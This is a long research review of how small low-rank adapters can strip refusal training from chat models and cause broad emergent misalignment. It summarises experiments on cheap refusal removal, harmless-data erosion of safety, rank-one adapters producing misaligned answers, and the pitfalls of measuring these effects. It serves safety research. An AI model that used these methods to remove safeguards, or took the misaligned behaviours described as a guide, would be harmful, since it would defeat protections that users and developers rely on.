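# Very small low-rank adapters that remove safety training or cause broad misalignment

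## What a low-rank adapter is and how small it can be

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes a large language model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while the model's original weights stay frozen. An adapter can teach a model to write database queries or answer in a company's house style, and it may take up a few megabytes when the model takes up many gigabytes. Since 2023, researchers have also used adapters to remove a chat model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests. They have also found that a very small adapter can make a model misbehave on subjects that the adapter's training examples didn't cover. If so little added weight can undo safety training, a developer who allows customers to train only small adapters may get less protection than that limit seems to provide. How much less depends on what "small" means, and people use the word for several different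 quantities.

### Weight matrices and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns turns an input vector x of length d_in into an output vector Wx of length d_out. Each entry of W is one weight, or parameter. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical Llama-family model as having seven such matrices in every layer. Four (query, key, value and output) are in the attention part, which moves information between tokens. The other three (up, down and gate) are in the feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own.

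Pretraining sets all these weights by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set. The most common form, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce example answers by slightly adjusting the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adapters, addresses the difficulty of storing a full copy of a large model for every task. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, each copy takes up 350 gigabytes.

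### The adapter formula

Write W′ for the matrix after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning learns a difference W′ − W with as many free entries as W itself. Hu and colleagues guessed that the useful part of this difference is much simpler, and forced it into a simple form:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. Training changes only A and B.

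The matrix A reduces the input vector x to r numbers, each measuring how strongly x points along one row of A. The matrix B turns these numbers back into a full-length vector by multiplying each one by a column of B and summing the results. The adapter scales this vector by a constant α divided by r and adds it to the ordinary output Wx. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the output of W. At the start of training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before.

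At rank one, A is a single row and B a single column. Take the row (3, 4) and the column (1, 2), and leave the strength at one. Their product is a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), the second row being twice the first. The input (1, 0) adds (3, 6) to the output, the input (0, 1) adds (4, 8), and the input (4, −3) adds nothing at all. Whatever the input, the addition is some multiple of (1, 2). So the direction of the change is fixed, but its amount depends on the input and can be zero or negative. (A two-by-two matrix has four entries anyway, so nothing is saved at this size.)

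That one number per token makes rank-one adapters unusually easy to inspect. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put a rank-one adapter on each of 448 matrices in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, trained the adapters on 1,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems, and recorded the 448 numbers at every token. One adapter responded consistently to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics. Together the adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but they achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. This shows that rank-one adapters can teach a model a substantial skill, though the result covers only one harmless skill in one model.

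Anyone who holds the weights can merge the adapter into the model by computing W′ once and storing it in place of W. The merged model has the same shape and speed as the original. Nearly every entry of the merged matrix may differ from the old one, even though training adjusted only a few thousand numbers. Low rank limits the directions in which the adapter can change the output, but not the size of the change. With a large α, or after long training, a rank-one adapter can change the output by a large amount in its single direction.

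This matters when comparing ranks, because two runs that differ in rank can easily differ in strength as well, and then rank alone cannot explain the difference in how the models behave. Hu and colleagues report that tuning α has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate, the size of each training step. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, point out that dividing by r shrinks the update as the rank grows, which is why some experimenters divide by the square root of r instead. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, compared a single rank-one adapter with rank-32 adapters throughout the model, and gave the rank-one adapter a much larger scale.

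### Counting the trained parameters

B has r × d_out entries and A has r × d_in, so an adapter on one matrix trains r(d_in + d_out) parameters. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-one adapter for it has 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 parameters, about 0.05% as many. At rank 32 the adapter has 262,144 parameters, about 1.6%. At a fixed rank, this percentage falls as the matrix grows, because the adapter's size is proportional to the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, while the matrix's size is their product.

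Matrices of this shape occur in Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) counts 64 of them, the query and value matrices of 32 layers, so adapting them all at rank one trains 524,288 parameters. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) adapt every attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 196 of them, seven in each of 28 layers. Their adapters train about 2.5 million parameters at rank one and 81 million at rank 32, roughly 0.03% and just over 1% of the model's 7.6 billion parameters.

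People use "rank one" for both a single rank-one adapter on one matrix and a set of rank-one adapters on every matrix, but the two are very different. The set on Qwen2.5-7B has about 300 times as many trained numbers as the worked example, which has 8,192. Each adapter in the set can shift the output of its own matrix in only one direction, but there are 196 of them, and the later ones receive inputs that the earlier ones have already changed. Their combined effect on the model's answers therefore need not lie along any one direction.

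### Five things that "small" can mean

A fine-tuning run can be small in the rank of its adapters, in the number of parameters it trains, in the number of matrices it adapts, in the number of examples it uses, or in what it costs. Rank and parameter count come apart most sharply. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) trains a rank-eight adapter that acts at one layer of Qwen3-8B. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) holds the rank at 32 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and compares adapters on the query, key and value matrices of all 28 layers with adapters on eight chosen layers. O'Neill and colleagues use rank 64 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that divides each feed-forward part among 128 parallel "experts", all of which get adapters of their own. With the counts from the previous paragraphs, and in order of size, the picture is this:

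| Where the adapter sits | Rank | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 1 | 8,192 |
| One layer of Qwen3-8B | 8 | 65,537 |
| 64 matrices of Llama-2-7B | 1 | 524,288 |
| 24 matrices of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 1.7 million |
| 196 matrices of Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | about 2.5 million |
| 84 matrices of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 6.0 million |
| 196 matrices of Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 81 million |
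| All experts and attention matrices of Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64 | about 2.6 billion |

The rank-eight adapter at one layer has about a fortieth of the parameters of a rank-one adapter applied everywhere in Qwen2.5-7B. A rank-64 adapter amounts to 8.4% of all parameters on the 30-billion-parameter model, and between 3.1% and 12.6% on the dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models that O'Neill and colleagues tested. A rule that caps the rank without restricting where adapters may go therefore only loosely limits the parameter budget, the total number of weights that training may change.

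For ordinary tasks, it matters somewhat where a fixed number of adapter parameters is placed. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3 adapters totalling 18 million parameters and varied their placement. On WikiSQL, a test of turning English questions into database queries, rank four on the query and value matrices reached 73.7% accuracy, and rank four on the query and key matrices reached 71.4%. Rank eight on the query matrices alone scored lower still. In a separate comparison, they let the number of parameters change with the rank. With the query and value matrices adapted, rank one scored 73.4% and rank 64 scored 73.5%, a gap well inside the run-to-run variation of half a point. With the query matrices alone, rank one scored only 68.8%. So a very low rank sufficed when the adapters covered enough kinds of matrix. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* reports a slightly higher average on commonsense benchmarks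 from adapting eight chosen layers than from adapting all 28 (62.2 against 60.4), so good placement can apparently substitute for wide coverage.

Hu and colleagues did not expect low rank to work for every task. Their counterexample was a task in a different language from the one the model had mostly learned in pretraining, where they thought retraining the whole model could certainly do better. Later evidence fits a milder version of this view. In 72 matched comparisons by O'Neill and colleagues, full fine-tuning always predicted the answers to held-out examples at least as well as LoRA did, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

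The number of training examples is separate from the adapter's size, and an adapter of any size can learn from a hundred examples or a million. Ward and colleagues used 1,000 worked solutions, which is at the low end. The emergent-misalignment experiments typically use several thousand harmful examples.

LoRA reduces the memory and time needed for training much less than it reduces the size of the saved file. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, a factor of 10,000. The graphics memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, a factor of about three and a half, and training ran about 25% faster. The savings are smaller because the frozen weights must still sit in memory and every example must still pass through them. LoRA saves memory because the training procedure stores extra values only for the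 weights it adjusts. Going from a hundred million trained parameters to a hundred thousand therefore saves little further memory, because most of those extra values are already gone. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA, however, lets people with much less hardware do the work. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, needed eight H100 data-centre processors for full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, but only one desktop-class processor to train adapters for the same model on the same data.

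Experiments on safety training differ in which of these quantities they reduce. Work on removing refusals has mostly stressed low cost and few examples. Work on emergent misalignment has reduced the rank to one and, at the extreme, adapted only one matrix. Research on mathematical reasoning has gone below the smallest parameter count ordinary LoRA allows, down to the 13 parameters trained by Morris and colleagues. A result about one kind of smallness does not carry over to another without further evidence. For instance, if rank-one adapters on every matrix can produce a behaviour, a single rank-one adapter may or may not be able to.

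### Safety training and refusals

A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it gets, harmful or not. Safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably. Developers usually do this in two stages, which Rao and colleagues summarise. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Preference optimisation then trains it towards the answers that people, or a second model trained on people's judgements, rate more highly.

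Two rates describe how well safety training holds. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The harmful-compliance rate is the share it answers, according to a human or automatic judge. The two may not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce something useless. A fall in refusals alone may therefore overstate how much harmful help the altered model gives.

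Safety training is a form of fine-tuning and acts on the same matrices as any later fine-tuning. Refusals are not stored in a separate part of the network, and freezing the original weights does not by itself preserve them, because the adapter adds its own term to the outputs of those weights.

### Emergent misalignment and how researchers measure it

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour on unrelated questions after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The standard covert training set is insecure code, where ordinary programming requests get answers with undisclosed security holes. In an overt set, such as bad medical advice, the harm is plain in the answers. Drake and Eberstadt used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 7,049 of bad medical advice. They matched each set with a harmless one of the same size to separate the effect of the harm from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

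A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful help when asked, while an emergently misaligned model gives harmful or hostile answers to people who didn't ask for them. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then tested it with StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. The test gave no strong signal, although the same model answered harmless questions badly. This result comes from one model and one main training set, so it can't establish how separate the two failures are in general, but it is reason enough not to treat the rate of one as evidence about the other.

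The usual measure of broad misalignment comes from Betley and colleagues, who first reported the effect in models trained on insecure code. It uses eight open questions, none of them about the subject of the training set. Experimenters sample many answers to each question, often 50, because the model's answers vary. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50 (Drake and Eberstadt) or above 50 (Rao and colleagues). The coherence condition excludes gibberish, which fine-tuning can also produce and which the judge might otherwise score as misaligned.

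Papers then divide by different totals. Betley and colleagues report misaligned answers as a share of the coherent ones. Drake and Eberstadt report them as a share of all answers, so that incoherent answers pull the rate down. Two imaginary models show how much can hang on this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled | 400 | 400 |
| Coherent answers | 300 | 160 |
| Coherent and misaligned answers | 30 | 24 |
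| Rate among all answers | 7.5% | 6% |
| Rate among coherent answers | 10% | 15% |

Model A looks worse on the first rate, and model B looks worse on the second. Both rates are valid, but the first is the chance that an answer is both coherent and misaligned, while the second is the chance that a coherent answer is misaligned. Fine-tuning that damages a model's general ability reduces the number of coherent answers, so the choice between dividing by all answers and dividing by only the coherent ones can determine which method seems more dangerous.

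The gap was smaller in a real experiment. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the insecure-code recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 6.6% of the coherent answers and 4.8% of all answers were misaligned, which implies that a little over a quarter of the answers were incoherent. With 400 answers, the 95% interval around 6.6% ran from 4.3% to 10.1%, so the sampling error was about as large as the gap. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses another total, which excludes answers that the judge marks as refusals or code and those it could not parse.

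The rate also depends on other choices, such as the prompt format. Drake and Eberstadt measured 4.8% misaligned answers for a general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B model when they asked the questions as plain text, and 2.1% when they used the model's normal chat format. The choice of judge seems to matter less, at least in their case, since their judge and OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed on whether an answer was misaligned for 97.8% of 678 answers. The cut-off at 30 is a bigger concern. An answer that scores 32 counts as fine and one that scores 28 as misaligned, so a gradual drift in a model's answers can appear as a jump in the rate. Rao and colleagues suggest that this may be why emergent misalignment seems sudden. This is a good reason to compare rates mainly within a single experiment, where the questions, format, judge and total stay the same.

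## Removing refusals with low-rank fine-tuning

Meta gave Llama 2-Chat extensive safety training before releasing its weights in 2023. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid most of that training with one graphics processor and less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. They trained low-rank adapters on synthetic harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They stored the 70-billion-parameter model's frozen weights at reduced precision so that it would fit on one processor.

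The main test had 783 harmful requests in seven categories, including hacking, harassment and misinformation. The original 70B model refused 744 of them (95%), and the altered model refused 5 (0.6%). The altered model also refused 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set. The change didn't reduce the model's general ability, as measured by two tests. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, went from 0.82 to 0.83.

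The change extended to a subject that was not in the training data. After training, Lermen and colleagues added an eighth category of 103 requests about copyright. The altered model refused 1.9% of all 886 requests, which implies about a dozen refusals on copyright. Many of the copyright requests were fairly harmless, though, so this is a mild test.

Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, such as mentions of ethical guidelines. For the altered 70B model, a human annotator also read all 886 answers and added the refusals that the search had missed. Nobody did this for the original model, so its true refusal rate may have been above 95%, and the fall in refusals is probably at least as large as reported. But counting refusals doesn't measure whether the answers would help anyone do harm. The MMLU score shows that the model kept its knowledge, so it's plausible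 that its harmful answers were useful, but nobody in this experiment graded them for accuracy. The researchers thought that models of that time could be misused only to a limited extent, and worried more about later ones.

A simple change to the prompt, without any fine-tuning, was enough to weaken the safety training of the original Llama 2-Chat models, which then refused only 35% to 55% of AdvBench prompts. With the same change, the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused none.

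Lermen and colleagues don't state the rank of their adapters or which matrices they adapted. They withheld the training data, the exact method and the altered weights to make misuse harder. Their result shows that removing refusals is cheap, but it doesn't show how low the rank can go. They knew of no technique that provably removes dangerous capabilities without damaging the model, so they suggested a more modest aim, a guarantee that a model resists harmful fine-tuning with LoRA "up to a certain rank". To offer that guarantee, a developer would need to know how refusals change as the rank rises, and later experiments provide little evidence about this.

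### Harmless training data

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when nobody intends it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on several kinds of data. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks with answers, made both models less safe too, though to a lesser extent. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

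Their test was more demanding than a search for phrases. It used 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. But their main Llama-2 results come from full fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI ran the training, and customers could choose only the number of passes through the data. So these results show that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but they provide little evidence about small adapters.

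In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained rank-eight adapters for seven chat models on far fewer harmless examples, between 5 and 200 from Alpaca. They then tested each model on 50 harmful requests not used in training. The table gives the harmful-compliance rates.

| Model | Before | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
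| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

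Before any training, Mistral already complied with 84% of the harmful requests and Llama with 30%, so Mistral's rise to 100% means little. The other five models are the striking cases because they started at 4% or lower. Training on five examples left four of them almost unchanged, but training on ten raised all five to at least 94% compliance.

Gemma is the exception. It complied with every request after 10 to 150 examples, but with only 68% after 200. The 68% is the mean of three runs that ranged from 48% to 80%, so the third must have been about 76%, and only one run was much lower than the others. Lee and colleagues also repeated the runs for Llama, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral, which all reached full compliance, but they report no repeats for the remaining models or for Gemma's other results.

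Fifty requests is a small sample, but it is enough for the main result. If a model complies with all 50, its true compliance rate could be as low as 93%, which is still far above the original 0% or 4%. The way the experiment counts compliance is a bigger worry. Lee and colleagues used both a rule that matches harmful strings and Llama Guard, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe, but they don't explain how they combined the two results. They print only the openings of a few Gemma answers, which are fluent and compliant. Withholding the rest is a sensible precaution, but it means readers can't judge whether competent help followed. They also don't report any test of general ability after training, so readers can't tell what else the adapters changed.

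Another of their measurements shows that the results depend heavily on the test. On 100 AdvBench prompts, with a different judge, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B refused only 14% of requests, although its harmful-compliance rate in the table is 30%. The two rates come from different prompts and needn't add up to 100%, but the 56-point shortfall is unexplained.

### A score for predicting fragility

Lee and colleagues ran the fine-tuning experiment to check a score that they compute before any fine-tuning, the Geometric Fragility Score. They run a chat model and its pretrained-only counterpart on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, and record the internal activations at each layer. In each layer ℓ, they look for the direction along which the chat model's activations vary much more than its counterpart's. They then measure how far apart the harmful and harmless requests lie along this direction,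 as a multiple of the spread within each group, and call the result d_ℓ. A second quantity, c_ℓ, is the overlap between this direction and a refusal direction that earlier work had found, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model with L layers, the score is

GFS = Σ (ℓ/L) · |d_ℓ| · (1 − c_ℓ)

A model scores high if it separates harmful from harmless requests strongly, in its later layers, and along directions far from the known refusal direction. Lee and colleagues treat a high score as a warning that fine-tuning may remove the model's refusals. Among the five models that started out safe, Gemma had the lowest score (1.315) and the lowest compliance after fine-tuning.

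This is weak evidence that the score works. The other four models all ended at 100%, so the experiment only separates Gemma from the rest, and a score with no predictive value would put Gemma lowest one time in five. The match also depends on using the results at 200 examples. With 25 examples, the only model below 100% was Tulu, which has the highest score of the five (2.285). Lee and colleagues claim an association at the end of training, not a calibrated forecast.

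They also tested whether such directions affect behaviour by deleting one direction from the activations at one layer while the model wrote its answers. Refusals fell detectably in four of six models, for instance from 31% to 8% in Mistral-7B-v0.2 and from 86% to 68% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Deleting a random direction changed little. The direction with the largest effect differed between models, and Gemma kept refusing nearly everything whichever tested direction they deleted.

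### Why larger studies find smaller losses

Two larger studies suggest that fine-tuning on harmless examples doesn't usually destroy a model's refusals. If ten such examples reliably did, nearly every customised chat model would have lost its refusals.

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, fine-tuned four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters, using about 20,800 harmless conversations in each run. They used rank-four LoRA and three other methods that train few parameters, and tested the resulting models on the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues. Across 235 fine-tuned models, the share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With LoRA, safety mostly held steady or improved slightly. The effect depended a good deal on the starting model. Only Gemma-7B lost a significant amount of safety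 on average, and safety varied most in Mistral-7B, whose developer says it has no moderation mechanism.

Taraghi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have understated the worst safety losses, because they left out 10 models that failed to run properly and 19 whose conversational quality had dropped sharply. In an extension with 96 more models trained on harmless programming tasks, overall safety did fall significantly.

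Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained adapters of rank 16 and 64 on five harmless datasets and tested four models on 1,840 harmful requests. They argue that experimenters should choose training settings as practitioners do, by how well the model learns its task. For four of the datasets, they report the version of each model that did best on the task. Llama Guard classified 5.1% of the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B's answers as harmful, compared with 3.6% to 7.8% for the versions trained on these four datasets. Qwen-3-4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school mathematics.

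These results are far from the 100% that Lee and colleagues found, and no experiment explains the difference. The amount of training could be part of the reason. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, so a very short run might end when the model is near its least safe. Gemma's lower rate after 200 examples fits this pattern, but the other six models don't show a recovery. The strength of the update could also matter, since a low rank doesn't limit it, and Lee and colleagues report neither the step size nor the number of passes. The prompts and judges also differ, and even before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful rate of 30% in one experiment and 5.1% in the other.

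These results vary too much to summarize with one number. They suggest that harmless data can remove refusals through a small adapter under some training settings, but that ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of examples often leaves most refusals in place.

A model's measured harmful rate can also rise because it has lost the ability to write proper answers, rather than because it has become less safe. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, its measured harmful rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But models trained on this dataset had learned to answer almost everything, including harmful requests, with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe.

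Compliance and harmfulness rates differed even when the answers were coherent. After training on Alpaca, models complied with requests more often than Llama Guard marked their answers as harmful, which suggests that they often gave safe answers without refusing. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose during training while harmfulness fell. Measured safety also depended on which requests were used. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

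Llama 2-Chat is unlikely to have stopped refusing just because it was producing gibberish, since it kept its exam scores and a person read its answers. The experiment by Lee and colleagues has no comparable check, so its figures of 100% are better evidence that refusals disappeared than that the answers gave capable harmful help.

### Adapters against full fine-tuning, and low ranks against high ones

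Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that LoRA damaged refusals more than full fine-tuning did in LLaVA-v1.5, even though LoRA trains far fewer weights. LLaVA-v1.5 takes both images and text, and its developers built it by fine-tuning Vicuna, a text-only chat model, on images with instructions. Zong and colleagues compared the LoRA and full-fine-tuning versions on text-only harmful requests, and counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. They then used Llama Guard to look for harmful examples in the training data, found 247, and retrained the models without them.

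| Model and training data | AdvBench, full | AdvBench, LoRA | XSTest, full | XSTest, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original data | 6.5% | 10.6% | 26.5% | 31.0% |
| 7B, cleaned data | 5.8% | 6.0% | 22.5% | 21.5% |
| 13B, original data | 2.1% | 4.4% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| 13B, cleaned data | 1.7% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 10.5% |

On the original data, LoRA lost more safety in all four comparisons. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small amount of data, and so picks up more from the few harmful examples. The results on the cleaned data mostly support this, since three of the four gaps nearly vanish or reverse. The exception is the 13B model on XSTest, where the gap only shrinks from nine of the 200 unsafe requests to eight. The differences are small in absolute terms, so they give reason to doubt that adapters are safer, but don't show that adapters are generally more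 dangerous.

For text-to-image models, by contrast, *SPQR* (2025) reports that LoRA often preserved safety at least as well as full fine-tuning did. It also compares ranks 4, 8 and 16 after harmless fine-tuning, and finds that models lost more safety at higher ranks. A guarantee "up to a certain rank" would need this kind of comparison, but the range of ranks is narrow, and text-to-image models don't refuse requests the way chat models do.

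There is less evidence on rank for chat models. Taraghi and colleagues varied the rank in a side experiment and found that it changed the size of the safety effects but not which methods did better. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained at ranks 16 and 64 but plot averages over their settings, so the effect of rank alone is hard to see. Lee and colleagues used only rank 8, which would train about 20 million parameters in total if applied to every matrix of a model like Qwen2.5-7B.

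Taraghi and colleagues' results for other fine-tuning methods suggest that the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to safety. IA3, which learns only vectors that rescale a model's existing activations, gave the most stable results. Prompt-Tuning, which learns only the vectors of a few artificial tokens placed before the user's text, tended to reduce safety and did significantly worse than IA3. Since both methods train very few parameters, the difference presumably comes from where those parameters act.

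Rank-one adapters have been studied for the reverse problem, adding refusals to a model that lacks them. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA training on refusal examples made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and that rank-one updates were enough for the best balance between safety and reasoning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that rank had only a slight effect when adapters added safety, and that very large ranks could weaken the gain. If a rank-one change in each adapted matrix can teach a model to refuse, a change of the same rank might well make it stop, although removal starts from a different model and uses different data. A developer who wants to guarantee refusals up to a certain rank would therefore need to test even rank one.

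## Broad misalignment from a rank-one adapter

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident when they fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They described it in a preprint in early 2025 and in *Nature* in January 2026. According to *EXPERT REACTION*, Scimex's summary of the *Nature* paper, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code about 80% of the time. The model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, false answers to factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the misaligned behaviours.

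To test whether the security holes were responsible, Betley and colleagues trained models on secure answers to the same requests, and these models stayed aligned. They also kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Models trained on this version showed no emergent misalignment on the standard questions. This suggests that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

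The rate varied widely between models. Drake and Eberstadt give about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model specialised in programming. Betley and colleagues put rank-32 adapters on every linear layer of the Qwen model, while OpenAI's customers fine-tune GPT models through the company's service, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes as changing the full weights. Because both the model and the training method differed, the gap between 20% and 4.7% doesn't show whether adapters produce less misalignment than full fine-tuning.

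The same work repeated the comparison of insecure and secure code on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two much larger Qwen models (235 and 397 billion parameters). Training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four, and the two Qwen models were trained only through rank-32 adapters. The effect is therefore not limited to small models or to full fine-tuning.

Harmless training data can also cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. A misalignment rate measured without a matched control may therefore overstate the effect of harm in the training data.

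### A single rank-one adapter

Turner and colleagues (2025) first showed that a single rank-one adapter could cause broad misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* as a reason to look for a small, structured change behind the misbehaviour. Rao and colleagues then set out to recreate Turner and colleagues' setup on Qwen2.5-14B. They chose the risky financial advice dataset from the earlier work because it had produced the strongest misalignment there, and had GPT-4o write safe answers to the same questions, which gave them 6,000 pairs of risky and safe answers.

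One version of the experiment used a single rank-one adapter, and another used rank-32 adapters throughout the model. During training, the model repeatedly answered the eight standard questions, and a smaller version of GPT-4o judged the answers. In both versions, misalignment rose sharply soon after training on the risky advice began. On a model of this size, one rank-one adapter has roughly ten to twenty thousand parameters, or about one for every million weights in the model.

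The single adapter's α was four times that of the rank-32 adapters, though. Under the standard formula, which divides α by the rank, its multiplier is 128 times as large. The experiment shows that one direction in one matrix is enough to cause broad misalignment when the multiplier is large. A rank-one adapter with a more ordinary scale might need much longer training to have the same effect, or might not have it at all.

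I expect the basic result to hold up, but the evidence for it covers a narrow range of settings. Rao and colleagues confirmed Turner and colleagues' finding but did not extend it far, because they used the same kind of adapter and the same risky advice. Drake and Eberstadt also found misalignment with low-rank adapters trained on insecure code, and how often it occurred depended on the adapter's rank.

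### One layer at a time

A separate experiment kept the insecure-code data but trained each adapter on a single layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers tested four of the model's 64 layers at ranks 4 and 32. Adapters at layers 21 and 41 produced strong misalignment, those at layer 31 produced a moderate amount, and those at layer 51 produced almost none. Rank 32 generally had a stronger effect than rank 4. These gradings are rough because the researchers compared scatter plots of alignment and coherence scores instead of calculating rates. Every adapter also made the model less coherent, and the layer-21 model often wrote code without being asked.

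They then tested whether a fixed vector could replace the adapter. For each rank-32 adapter, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on an unrelated task and recorded the difference between their activations at the adapted layer for each token. They averaged the differences that pointed in similar directions, multiplied the resulting vector by a constant, and added it to the original model's activations at that layer.

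This partly worked. The vectors from layers 21, 31 and 41 made the original model misaligned, but only after the researchers multiplied them by about 150, 35 and 20. When the vectors caused as much misalignment as the adapters, the model's answers were less coherent than they were with the adapters. The researchers concluded that a single vector at a single layer doesn't account for the whole effect.

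That conclusion is compatible with the rank-one result, because the strength of a rank-one adapter's effect varies with the input. The extracted vector was added at the same strength at every token, which may be why it damaged coherence. How the vectors are extracted and where they are added could matter too. Cao and colleagues added vectors at several neighbouring layers of Qwen3.5-27B, and only while the model read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. On harmful requests, their vectors produced coherent harmful answers slightly more often than fine-tuning on insecure code did. When they raised the strength too far, nearly all the answers became incoherent.

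### Whether the change is sudden

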